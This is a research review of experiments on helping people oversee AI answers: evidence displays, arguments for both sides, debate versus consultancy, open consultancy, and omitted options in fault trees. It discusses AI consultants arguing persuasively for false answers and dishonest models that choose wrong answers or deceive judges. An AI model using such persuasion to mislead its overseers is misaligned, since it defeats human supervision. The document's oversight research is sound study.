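| Options | 3 | 3 ports; coast guard or not | 2 | 2 |
| AI wrong | 50% | 50% | 25% | 30% |
| Recommendation in the comparison group | One answer | One answer, or probabilities | A probability | Yes or no |
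| Effect of evidence without a recommendation | Better Brier score, less over-reliance | Mixed Brier scores, less over-reliance on ports | No clear benefit, slower | No clear gain in accuracy, slower |

The number of options probably matters a lot. With only two, evidence for one is evidence against the other, and swapping the hypotheses in the formula just changes the sign of each weight. If a university degree counts 0.5 towards an above-median income, it counts −0.5 towards a below-median one, so the overseer learns nothing new by examining the rival answer. With three price ranges, evidence against "high" doesn't show whether "low" or "medium" is better, so the overseer can learn more by examining each. The ship experiment fits this account, because the same people relied on the algorithm differently when choosing among three ports but showed no detectable difference when making a yes-or-no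 decision about the coast guard.

Another likely reason is how much the recommendation shows about the AI's uncertainty. In the house-price experiment, people who saw a single answer couldn't tell a close call from a clear one, while the evidence for every option made the difference visible. In the income experiment, the recommendation was itself a probability. Someone who reads that the AI gives a 55% chance of a high income knows the case is close without having to work it out from two lists of facts. Similarly, on the choice of port, evidence for every option beat a single answer in three scenarios but beat probabilities in only one.

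A designer who wants overseers to notice uncertainty might therefore do nearly as well by showing the AI's probabilities, which takes less reading than the evidence. But people in the ship experiment over-relied on the AI less when they saw evidence than when they saw probabilities. This approach also works only if the AI's probabilities are trustworthy.

The AI's error rate also matters, because a format that makes people follow the AI less can help more when the AI is wrong half the time than when it is wrong a quarter of the time. Kornowicz's Brier scores combine cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, so better decisions on the AI's mistakes could have cancelled out worse decisions on the rest.

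His participants also needed less help. People without any AI scored 0.200 on average, close to the model's 0.178, and 44% of them beat it. Most people have some idea of who earns more than the median, so the evidence may have added little to what they had already thought of.

Kornowicz points to the way the evidence appeared. In the house-price experiment, some of it was on the screen from the start. His own results hint that this matters, because people who saw the evidence immediately scored 0.185, while those who had to click for the same evidence scored 0.230. But he notes that when some evidence is on the screen from the start, whichever option appears first could become an anchor, which would bring back the problem that removing the recommendation was meant to solve.

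### From volunteers to medicine

All four experiments used online volunteers, whereas Miller's proposal is for professionals who are accountable for their decisions. Le and colleagues have since extended their work to skin cancer, which is closer to Miller's original example. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes their tool, EvaSkan. The user uploads a magnified photograph of a patient's skin, picks a possible diagnosis, and sees which features of the image count for and against it.

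In the experiment, each participant judges 16 images, eight with a recommendation and eight with evidence for whichever diagnosis they select. For every image, they rate the likelihood of seven diagnoses, including melanoma and ordinary moles, from 0 to 100. They then rate their preference between the two versions from −5 to 5 and discuss it in an interview. Because everyone uses both versions, a difference between the versions can't be due to one group being more skilled. Le and colleagues describe their findings on houses and skin cancer as promising.

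The supplement to the experiment, *Domain 2*, lists the seven image features used as evidence. Two are called "irregular pigmentation" and a third is called "dark irregular pigmentation". If these usually appear together, a user who adds up their weights could count much the same observation three times. Another feature is lines made by hair, which seems an odd basis for diagnosing cancer. A doctor could ignore this feature if it were listed as evidence, but wouldn't know the model had used it if shown only a recommendation.

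Language models can also produce the evidence. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *An approach to Evaluative AI through Large Language Models*, built a tool that gives people pros and cons in conversation, and they report that a user study strongly supports it. Conversation may be easier to follow than a bar chart. But the weight of evidence depends on how common a fact is under each hypothesis, and a language model can write a persuasive reason for or against an option without estimating that.

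## Do a language model's arguments for both answers help people catch its mistakes?

Arguments for both answers probably help people catch some mistakes, but they also make people less confident in the model when it is right. In the most direct test, people who read arguments for both answers were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. They were not significantly more accurate overall than people who only chatted with the model, and the probabilities they gave were worse.

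### One model, two instructions

As in double consultancy, the same model writes both arguments. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a claim and ten Wikipedia passages and asked it to "explain in a short paragraph why the claim is true". They then repeated the request with "false" instead of "true".

One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins among baseball managers. The argument against the claim gave his real rank, fifth. The argument for it only repeated that he ranks third. Both cited Wikipedia with equal confidence. As with the two Lojban verbs, the reader would have to look up which rank is right.

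A rival argument can come from asking the model the same question repeatedly, without instructing it to argue for the other answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an assistant that shows a rival argument only when the user's trust in the assistant is high. The model answers the question ten times, giving its reasoning each time. The assistant then shows the reasoning from an attempt that reached the other answer, but has no rival argument to show if all ten attempts agree.

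Training can also affect how useful the arguments are. If each debater has only one turn, a debate looks the same to the judge as double consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues still found that judges were more accurate with arguments from models trained to win debates than with arguments from models trained for double consultancy. The experiments below used models without this training.

### Four hard questions

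Recchia and colleagues gave each of 192 people one question on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on Lojban grammar. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right about three of each person's four questions. People knew only that the model was right most of the time.

Participants first gave a probability for each answer without help. Half of them then read an argument for each answer, knowing that at least one of the arguments must contain a flaw. Everyone then chatted with the model and gave a final probability, typically spending seven minutes on each question. Participants were not supposed to look anything up elsewhere.

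The paper is inconsistent about which model produced the arguments. In the introduction to the experiment, the researchers write that it was GPT-4, which scored 75% on the questions. In the method and appendix, they write that people chatted with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, which also produced the arguments and scored 75%. The second account is more detailed and probably correct.

| | With both arguments | Without them |
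|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 73% | 69% |
| Average shift towards the model's answer, in log odds | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

Before getting help, people were right 55% of the time. After chatting with the model, the two groups improved to 73% and 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group did better than the model itself, which was right 75% of the time.

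In the second row, a shift of 1.60 would take someone from 50% to 83% sure of the model's answer, while a shift of 1.07 would take them from 50% to 74%. So people who read both arguments deferred to the model less.

People who read the arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so someone should repeat it, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so if the whole 4-point difference in overall accuracy came from those questions, they did about 16 points better on them.

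A planned comparison was less encouraging. The researchers expected the arguments to help people distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and so move much further towards the right ones, but they found no clear sign of this. The arguments may simply have made people more doubtful about all the model's answers.

General doubt could still improve accuracy on the model's errors. Across both groups, people found the wrong answers less convincing, shifting towards them by an average of 0.80 in log-odds, compared with 1.51 for the right answers. Someone starting at 50% would end up 69% sure of a wrong answer and 82% sure of a right one. If people then lost the same amount of confidence in every answer, more of the wrong ones would fall below 50%, which counts as rejecting them.

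### How accuracy can rise while probabilities get worse

Because the Brier score also counts confidence, it can get worse while accuracy improves.

Suppose a model is right about six questions out of eight. One overseer puts 80% on the model's answer every time, so they get six questions right, catch neither error and have a Brier score of 0.19. A second overseer reads arguments for both answers, finds it hard to choose, and puts only 55% on the answer they pick each time. They agree with the model on the six questions it got right and catch one of its two errors. They get seven questions right, but their Brier score is worse, at about 0.22, because their hesitation worsens the score on the six questions the model got right by more than it improves the score on the other two.

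Recchia and colleagues explain their own result in a similar way. The two groups were about equally accurate, but people who hadn't read the arguments were more confident in the model's answers, and the model was usually right. The researchers warn that the result might not hold in other conditions.

The researchers probably calculated each Brier score by adding the squared errors for both answers, which doubles the score. Both groups' reported scores are worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Without the doubling, people who were right about 70% of the time could hardly have scored so badly, unless they were nearly certain when they were wrong and unsure when they were right. Halving the scores gives about 0.16 without the arguments and 0.19 with them. With the arguments, people did no better than if they had put 75% on the model's answer every time.

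### How people caught the errors

Each of the 192 people saw one question that the model had got wrong. Of these people, 72 caught the error, so over-reliance across the two groups was just over 60%.

Some of these successes took little skill. In 20 cases, the model supported the right answer during the chat, although it had got the question wrong when the researchers asked it earlier, so the person only had to believe it. Another 12 had causes such as guessing, selecting an option by mistake or already knowing the answer. In the remaining 40, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or did both.

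The instructions had recommended this kind of questioning. They suggested occasionally resetting the conversation, because the model tended to stick to its mistakes, and then asking about the same facts in a different way. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

### Twenty minutes of research

Their second experiment gave people a single recommended answer, without rival arguments, and plenty of time to check it by looking things up.

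The researchers had 106 freelancers answer 48 questions each, in the same four fields. For each question, people saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also saw a list of questions GPT-4 had written that might help them check its answer. For the sentence about crying at a funeral, the first two items on the list were about the exact meanings of *klaku* and *krixa*.

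The lists didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who didn't. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert's research.

After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. This happened even when they could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any of GPT-4's claims made people more confident in its conclusion. For example, the third question on the funeral list was whether the opening words of the first sentence mean "At the funeral, I". Confirming this might feel like progress, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the two sentences, because both begin with those words.

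Ten other people did the research without AI help and were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else. Two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. That may not mean much with a group this small, but seeing the answers had no obvious benefit.

### Earlier experiments

The first experiments on opposed arguments used arguments written by people, as a step towards training models to write them. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The writers argued for an assigned answer to each question, right or wrong, and picked up to three quotations to support it. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if that answer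 was wrong.

The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question, too little time to read the story. Some had only the story, some also had quotations for both answers, and some had the story, the quotations and the arguments. About half of the questions included a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% with the quotations, and 72% with the quotations and arguments. On the other questions, judges who saw the arguments scored 3 to 5 percentage points lower than those who saw only the quotations.

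The quotations helped, but the arguments added nothing. Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an answer if the argument for it was longer, although the arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a survey said they ignored the arguments because they didn't trust them.

The researchers thought the arguments might have failed because neither writer responded to the other. They added a round of counter-arguments in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but it didn't help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with three rounds and a newer model.

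In the ChatGPT experiment with the claim about Joe Torre, Si and colleagues asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. Half of the claims were false, and their writers had tried to make them hard to judge. The table shows how often people were right when ChatGPT's usual single explanation gave the right verdict, as it did for 78% of the claims, and when it didn't.

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
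|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

Showing people arguments for both answers cut over-reliance, where they gave the same wrong answer as ChatGPT, from 65% to 44%. But it also raised under-reliance, where they rejected ChatGPT's correct answer, from 13% to 27%. Both changes were statistically significant, even though each group had only 16 people.

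Showing both sides raised people's accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. At those rates, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time, and ChatGPT was wrong 22% of the time.

Reading the Wikipedia passages worked at least as well as reading both arguments. This makes sense because ChatGPT wrote the arguments from the same passages and sometimes added mistakes. But people took two and a half minutes per claim with the passages, compared with one minute with the single explanation.

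When people explained how they had chosen between the two sides, the most common reason, given in 42% of cases, was that one argument was more convincing. In another 27%, both arguments supported the same answer. For example, one false claim referred to the only verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane*. ChatGPT's argument for the claim included the fact that there was more than one sled, so readers knew the claim was false.

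Other arguments for the wrong side had equally obvious flaws. When ChatGPT argued against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, it wrote that the planet's 14 known moons contradicted the claim. Part of the benefit of seeing both sides therefore came from how badly ChatGPT argued for false answers. A model that argued better for false answers would give readers fewer clues like these.

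### Sources without a rival conclusion

If people do as well with the original passages as with a rival argument, an overseer may not need the argument. Two more recent fact-checking studies examined the effect of showing people an AI's sources, but neither had the AI argue for a rival conclusion.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that people relied too much on an AI fact-checker when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. People trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence.

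Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims to check. For each claim, people saw an AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open two documents it had used. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, and others read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain. Everyone then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

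The explanations of uncertainty came closest to presenting a rival case, because they included evidence against the verdict as well as evidence for it. People who read them used 32% of the AI's wrong verdicts and 71% of its right ones, compared with 39% and 76% for people who read the ordinary explanations. These differences could be due to chance. Some people also found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing.

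Across all the groups, people used 36% of the wrong verdicts. This figure isn't comparable to the 65% over-reliance among people who read ChatGPT's explanations, because people here could ask for more research, which is easier than deciding that the AI is wrong and the opposite is true. Every group could also open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents reduced over-reliance. Nearly two-thirds of people opened both documents for every claim, and people reported using the documents more often than anything else on the screen.

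### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 used more recent models and a slightly different format. The researchers showed people the answers that the model rated most likely, with a short explanation of each, instead of telling the model to argue for each answer.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about. The answer that most people gave was right 38% of the time with this help and 28% without it. But GPT-5-mini's own first choice was also right 38% of the time, and people improved mainly on the questions it had got right. They tended to settle on the first suggestion and dismiss the second, even when the second was right.

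*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent this by showing people up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet in random order and hiding how confident the model was in each. The 416 participants worked on nearly 4,000 questions, including some about whether an AI was being deceptive or whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Groups of three people were right 62% of the time with the list of answers and 63% without it.

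That difference is small, but which questions people got right changed a lot. Their accuracy fell from 37% to 21% on the questions Claude got wrong and rose by 7 points on those it got right. For one set of detailed, unsafe plans, the share of correct judgments fell from 90% to 81%.

The list often included the right answer even when Claude ranked a wrong one first. But in those cases, people who picked an answer from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in one set of questions and 16% in another. Picking at random would have been right at least a third of the time. Hiding Claude's ranking didn't stop people from making the same mistakes, perhaps because Claude's explanation of its top-ranked answer was more persuasive than the others, or because people and Claude were likely to choose the same wrong answer.

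The next table compares people who saw more than one answer or argument with people who had no AI help.

| What people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for both sides (Si and colleagues) | +12 points | +7 points |
| The two likeliest answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17 points | +5 points |
| Up to three likely answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7 points | −16 points |

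The two gains in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. The 16-point fall is based on far more questions, but Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove the list caused it. They also judged whether Claude was right or wrong using answers it had given separately. For two sets of factual questions, Claude could search the web when giving those answers, but not when helping people.

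Neither of the 2026 studies included people who saw only the model's top answer, so they can't show whether several answers are better than one. The ChatGPT experiment did make that comparison. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw both sides did 21 points better than people who saw its single explanation, but only 7 points better than people who had no help. Much of the second argument's apparent benefit may therefore come from avoiding the harm done by a single wrong recommendation.

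## Does it help if the two sides can answer each other?

In four experiments, human judges were 9 or 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing one AI argue for a randomly picked answer. It is much less clear whether the debaters' replies to each other caused the improvement, or whether debate would beat an AI that could choose which answer to argue for.

The claim about Joe Torre, the baseball manager, shows what replies might add. ChatGPT's two arguments gave him different ranks, but neither mentioned the other. In a debate, the side with the right rank could quote its source and challenge the opponent to do the same. The judge would learn something from whether and how the opponent answered.

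Whether it helps to let the two sides answer each other depends on whether lies are easier to refute than to tell convincingly, as Michael and colleagues explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. If they are, a claim becomes more believable when the opponent can't refute it.

### How a debate runs

In most experiments, the debaters are two copies of the same model, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. Each writes an opening statement without seeing the other's, and they reply to each other in later rounds. The judge picks an answer after the last round, usually the third.

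Some judges are swayed by which debater they read first, so researchers often show each debate in both orders. The effect can be large when the judge is an AI. Carro and colleagues found that one small model was right 68% of the time when the debater with the right answer came first, and 27% when that debater came second.

Researchers usually compare debate with ordinary consultancy, in which the judge questions a single AI that has to defend the wrong answer half the time. The consultant can typically write twice as much per round as each debater, so that judges in both formats have a similar amount to read.

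### Stories the judge couldn't read

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. Each question was about a science-fiction story. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the short passages of it that they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue.

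*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had language models debate and 21 people judge. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the most persuasive one. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

| Who argued | Judges right after debate | Judges right after consultancy |
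|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

Debate had no advantage in the second row, probably because GPT-4 argued badly. It quoted less than half as much new evidence per round as the human debaters, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

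Debate may become more useful as AIs get better at arguing. As Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive arguments, an AI judge became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. A more persuasive consultant is better at defending a false answer, but in a debate the opponent has improved just as much.

Michael and colleagues also examined why human judges went wrong. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opposing debater could have quoted it. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 25% of them, the judge had stopped after the opening statements, before either side could reply. There were only about 25 mistakes in each format, so these percentages are rough.

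Judges scored higher the more probability they put on the right answer, and they lost a little for each extra round. A judge who answered 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Judges did slightly better than that in debates between people, averaging −0.89. They did worse in human consultancies and in both formats with GPT-4, where their averages were between −1.16 and −1.24.

The experiment also wasn't fully randomised, since the researchers added consultancy several months after they began collecting debates. Like the analysts in the Zuma trial, the judges had no favourite to give up. In 91% of debates, they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

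### When there is nothing hidden to reveal

In both experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't, so any format that brought out the right passages could help the judges a lot. The judges could also trust that the quotations were real, whereas the reviewer with the Lojban sentence has no such guarantee about what *klaku* means.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate with and without a hidden text, using AI models as judges on nine sets of questions. When only the debaters could read an article, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than alone. But judges did better still when they could read the article themselves.

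The other questions covered subjects such as mathematics, science and logic, and the judge had the same information as the debaters. On the text-only questions, debate helped one middling judge and made no clear difference to another. The weakest judge and a judge that was the same model as the debaters both did worse with debate than when answering alone. Debate still beat consultancy throughout, but in these cases the judge often did at least as well with neither.

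These results may not carry over to people. Kenton and colleagues suspect that language models are much more used to answering questions than to judging debates. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, human judges benefited from debates that barely helped most of the AI judges.

Kenton and colleagues also cut the debates from three rounds to one, which left the judge with two opening statements and no replies. Accuracy didn't change significantly, and they note that Khan and colleagues found the same for questions about stories. This is the most direct evidence on whether replies help, and it suggests the benefit of debate over consultancy comes mainly from hearing a second side.

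Little evidence from human judges contradicts this. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from adding a round of counter-arguments. Later experiments with people compared full debates with consultancy, which removes both the opponent and the replies, so they can't isolate the effect of the replies. Kenton and colleagues used models with no training in debate, and they think trained debaters might learn to make better use of later rounds.

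### Claims people already have opinions about

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on people who did have opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge whether specific claims were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, which someone who strongly believes in masks could easily get wrong.

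GPT-4o argued both sides and had scientific sources to cite, and judges could ask questions between rounds. The table shows how often judges were right before and after. The last two rows combine results that Rahman and colleagues report separately for consultants who agreed with the judge's first answer and those who disagreed.

| What people saw | Mainstream views | Sceptical views |
|---|---|---|
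| Debate | 64% → 71% | 62% → 69% |
| Consultancy | 63% → 56% | 59% → 64% |
| Consultant arguing for the truth | 63% → 86% | 61% → 82% |
| Consultant arguing for a falsehood | 64% → 29% | 58% → 47% |

Overall, people were right 70% of the time after debate and 60% after consultancy. Their probability estimates were also more accurate after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better).

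Debate helped people with mainstream views and sceptics equally. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that its advantage over consultancy was larger for people with mainstream views (15 points) than for sceptics (5 points, which could be due to chance). This difference arose because dishonest consultants fooled people with mainstream views much more easily. Perhaps people who are sceptical about official advice are also more sceptical about an AI's.

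The researchers also suggest that people often resisted a consultant who disagreed with them, but their figures show more deference than resistance. In 140 sessions, people who had started with the right answer faced a consultant arguing for the wrong one, and about half gave up the right answer. When the person had started out wrong and the consultant was right, three-quarters switched.

### A gain from a low start

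Carro and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 507 people in five experiments. Each person judged a pair of statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. In one pair, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that the country had funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

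Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements over three rounds. The debater defending the true statement cited Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied, in effect, that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. The judge could see all the text but couldn't check either side's facts.

Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 in the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Confidence rose less in the debate group, from 58 to 68.

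The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. If everyone had forgotten their first answer and guessed, the group would have gained almost 9 points, more than half of its actual improvement. But most people kept their first answer. Only 23 switched, 19 from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. If 23 people had switched without regard to the truth, about 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer, and the group would have gained only about 4 points.

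However, the low starting score probably exaggerated the gain. Two other groups in the study also read a debate and answered again before discussing it. Across all three groups, which had 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. A 10-point gain from near 50% is more believable than a 16-point gain from 41%, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker. Carro and colleagues' main tests compare each group with its own starting point. In their final answers, 53 of 92 people were right after debate and 39 of 80 after consultancy. That 9-point gap could easily be due to chance, and so could the gap when all 324 people who read debates are included. The debate group improved by 19 points more than the consultancy group, which is less likely to be due to chance, but the debate group's low starting point favors it in this comparison.

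Debate also didn't fully overcome people's earlier beliefs. Before seeing the specific statements, everyone had said which of two general claims they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft had flown reliably or that they never had. In the main debate group, accuracy among people who held the false general belief rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong after reading the debate.

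### Voting and talking it over

Carro and colleagues then looked at whether several judges would do better than one. They formed 72 groups of three judges who had read the same debate. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the second figure was the highest accuracy in the study.

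Much of this is arithmetic. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least two of them are right is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

Voting raises 60% accuracy to about 65% and lowers 45% accuracy to about 43%. The vote's 19-point improvement is therefore larger than the debate's effect on each person. Weighting votes by confidence adds only two more correct groups out of 72.

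The judges never met, so voting could cancel out some of their separate mistakes. Voting wouldn't help if the same misleading argument had persuaded most of them.

Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy. After reading a debate, 127 people discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Another 105 people discussed a debate with two AI models, and their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance. An organisation with three reviewers might do better to collect their answers separately than to have them meet.

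### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

In consultancy, the AI adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, and nobody would choose an adviser like that. In *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024), Fabien Roger objects that this makes consultancy too easy for debate to beat, because it is roughly a one-round debate with one side removed at random. He thinks researchers should compare debate with open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to argue for.

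In the version Roger has in mind, the AI chooses an answer and justifies it, and training rewards it for convincing a human judge. If true answers are generally easier to argue for, even a dishonest AI will learn to choose them. After training, people can just accept the answer it chooses.

He argues that this could sometimes beat debate. If arguments for the truth are slightly more convincing on average, but the success of any particular argument is mostly luck, a judge who compares two arguments will do little better than guess. But an AI that can't predict the luck should choose the true answer every time, because that gives it the best chance of convincing the judge. It can also work through the problem before choosing an answer, whereas an honest calculation doesn't help a debater who was assigned the wrong one.

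Michael and colleagues used the random baseline because they meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training an AI on human approval. If the people rating its answers can't tell true from false, the AI may learn only to sound right.

In reply to Roger, one of the researchers behind the debate experiments gave a further reason for starting both formats at 50–50. A judge can score well by deferring to an AI that is usually right, without supervising it. Starting at 50–50 shows how much useful information each format gives the judge. The researcher agreed that nobody should use random consultancy in practice, but thought open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the AI also chooses its answer. Roger accepted that the random baseline is useful for testing whether debate works, though not for finding the best way to use an AI that can't be trusted.

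Khan questioned Roger's assumption that the truth is easier to argue for. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A non-expert who read only one might accept it, but a judge in a debate would have to compare the two. If the truth has no advantage when an AI argues alone, nothing stops a dishonest AI that can choose its answer from choosing the wrong one. Roger conceded that debate will probably work better for very capable AIs, but said only experiments can show when the difference begins to matter.

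Kenton and colleagues ran a version of the comparison with AI judges, but without training the debaters or consultants. The AI's own choice was right for 88% of the questions with a hidden article and 84% of the text-only questions without one. Judges noticed its wrong choices much more often in debate than in consultancy, but they were also somewhat less likely to agree with its correct ones. Because the AI was usually right, debate didn't improve accuracy overall, and on the questions with a hidden article, debate did worse than open consultancy.

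Roger wasn't surprised that open consultancy did badly when the AI was mistaken. Discussing Kenton and colleagues' results, he described it as a way to find out what a model believes, not to catch its mistakes. That makes it a hard baseline to beat on overall accuracy but a poor tool for an overseer who suspects that the AI is wrong.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, people across both groups were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. At those rates, a consultant that was right about 70% of the time would leave people roughly as accurate as debate did, and a better one would leave them more accurate. The true threshold may be somewhat higher, because an AI that chooses its own answer will tend to be wrong on harder questions, where people are also less likely to notice the error.

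## What happens when a hypothesis is missing or the sides are unequal?

People can compare rival answers fairly and still choose badly because of what they were given to compare. If the right answer isn't on the list, they barely notice that it's missing. If one side is much weaker, giving both sides equal space makes them look closer in strength than they are. Irrelevant facts can weaken the effect of useful ones, and an AI that writes every case may argue best for the answer it would already give.

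### Causes nobody listed

In nearly all the experiments so far, one of the options was guaranteed to be right. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested what happens when a list leaves out likely answers. They describe the experiment in a chapter called *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

College students saw a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that won't start. They estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Some saw six named causes and a seventh branch called "all other problems". Others saw a tree that left out three of the named causes. Everyone's instructions included a warning that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility.

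| Cause | Full tree | Short tree A | Short tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | not shown |
| Starting system | 20% | not shown | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14% | not shown | 34% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5% | not shown | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| *What "other" should have been* | | *47%* | *61%* |

The last row adds the full-tree group's estimates for the missing causes to its estimate for "other". With tree A, "other" should have risen from 8% to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. The students gave most of the missing causes' share to the causes still listed. Battery trouble rose from 26% to 43%, although the students had learned nothing new about batteries.

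The skin-cancer mock-up for Evaluative AI carries the same risk because it highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. If the patient has one of the other four, the evidence on the screen may only help the doctor choose between wrong answers.

A second study repeated the result and found that people who saw a short tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. Similarly, when an overseer has to decide whether an AI agent's plan is safe, a list of five possible failures may be reassuring only because the AI didn't think of a sixth. Slovic and colleagues give a real example of an overlooked cause from the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The reactor had five emergency cooling systems, but their cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five.

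Expertise helps somewhat. The researchers gave the task to 29 car mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average. With tree A, the mechanics put "other" at 22%, when it should have been 44%. They made about 40% of the increase they should have made, while the students made only 16%. That is a bigger difference than Slovic and colleagues suggest when they call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. The groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also found that people who knew more about the subject adjusted better, though still not enough.

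*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) found that the error arose mainly because people don't readily think of causes that nothing on the page brings to mind. Vague categories added to the error. For example, someone who sees no branch for the starting system might count a faulty starter motor as battery trouble. Russo and Kolzow also tested whether people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. They varied how credible the tree's origin seemed, and found that credibility explained none of the error. So a note saying "this list may be incomplete" probably won't help an overseer much, and the original instructions already contained one.

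The number of options listed also affects how probable people think each one is. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports five studies in which people's probabilities were biased towards an equal split among the options they saw. The proposed explanation is that people start by giving every option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Even leading experts in decision analysis showed this bias, although it was weaker when people knew the subject well.

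The drift towards equal shares can't fully explain the car results. Tree A has four branches, so equal shares would be 25% each. Students who started at 25% and adjusted too little should have given "other" between 25% and 47%, but they gave it 14%. The missing causes must also have seemed rarer than they were. The drift still matters for overseers, because those shown two answers would move towards 50–50 however good the AI's record is.

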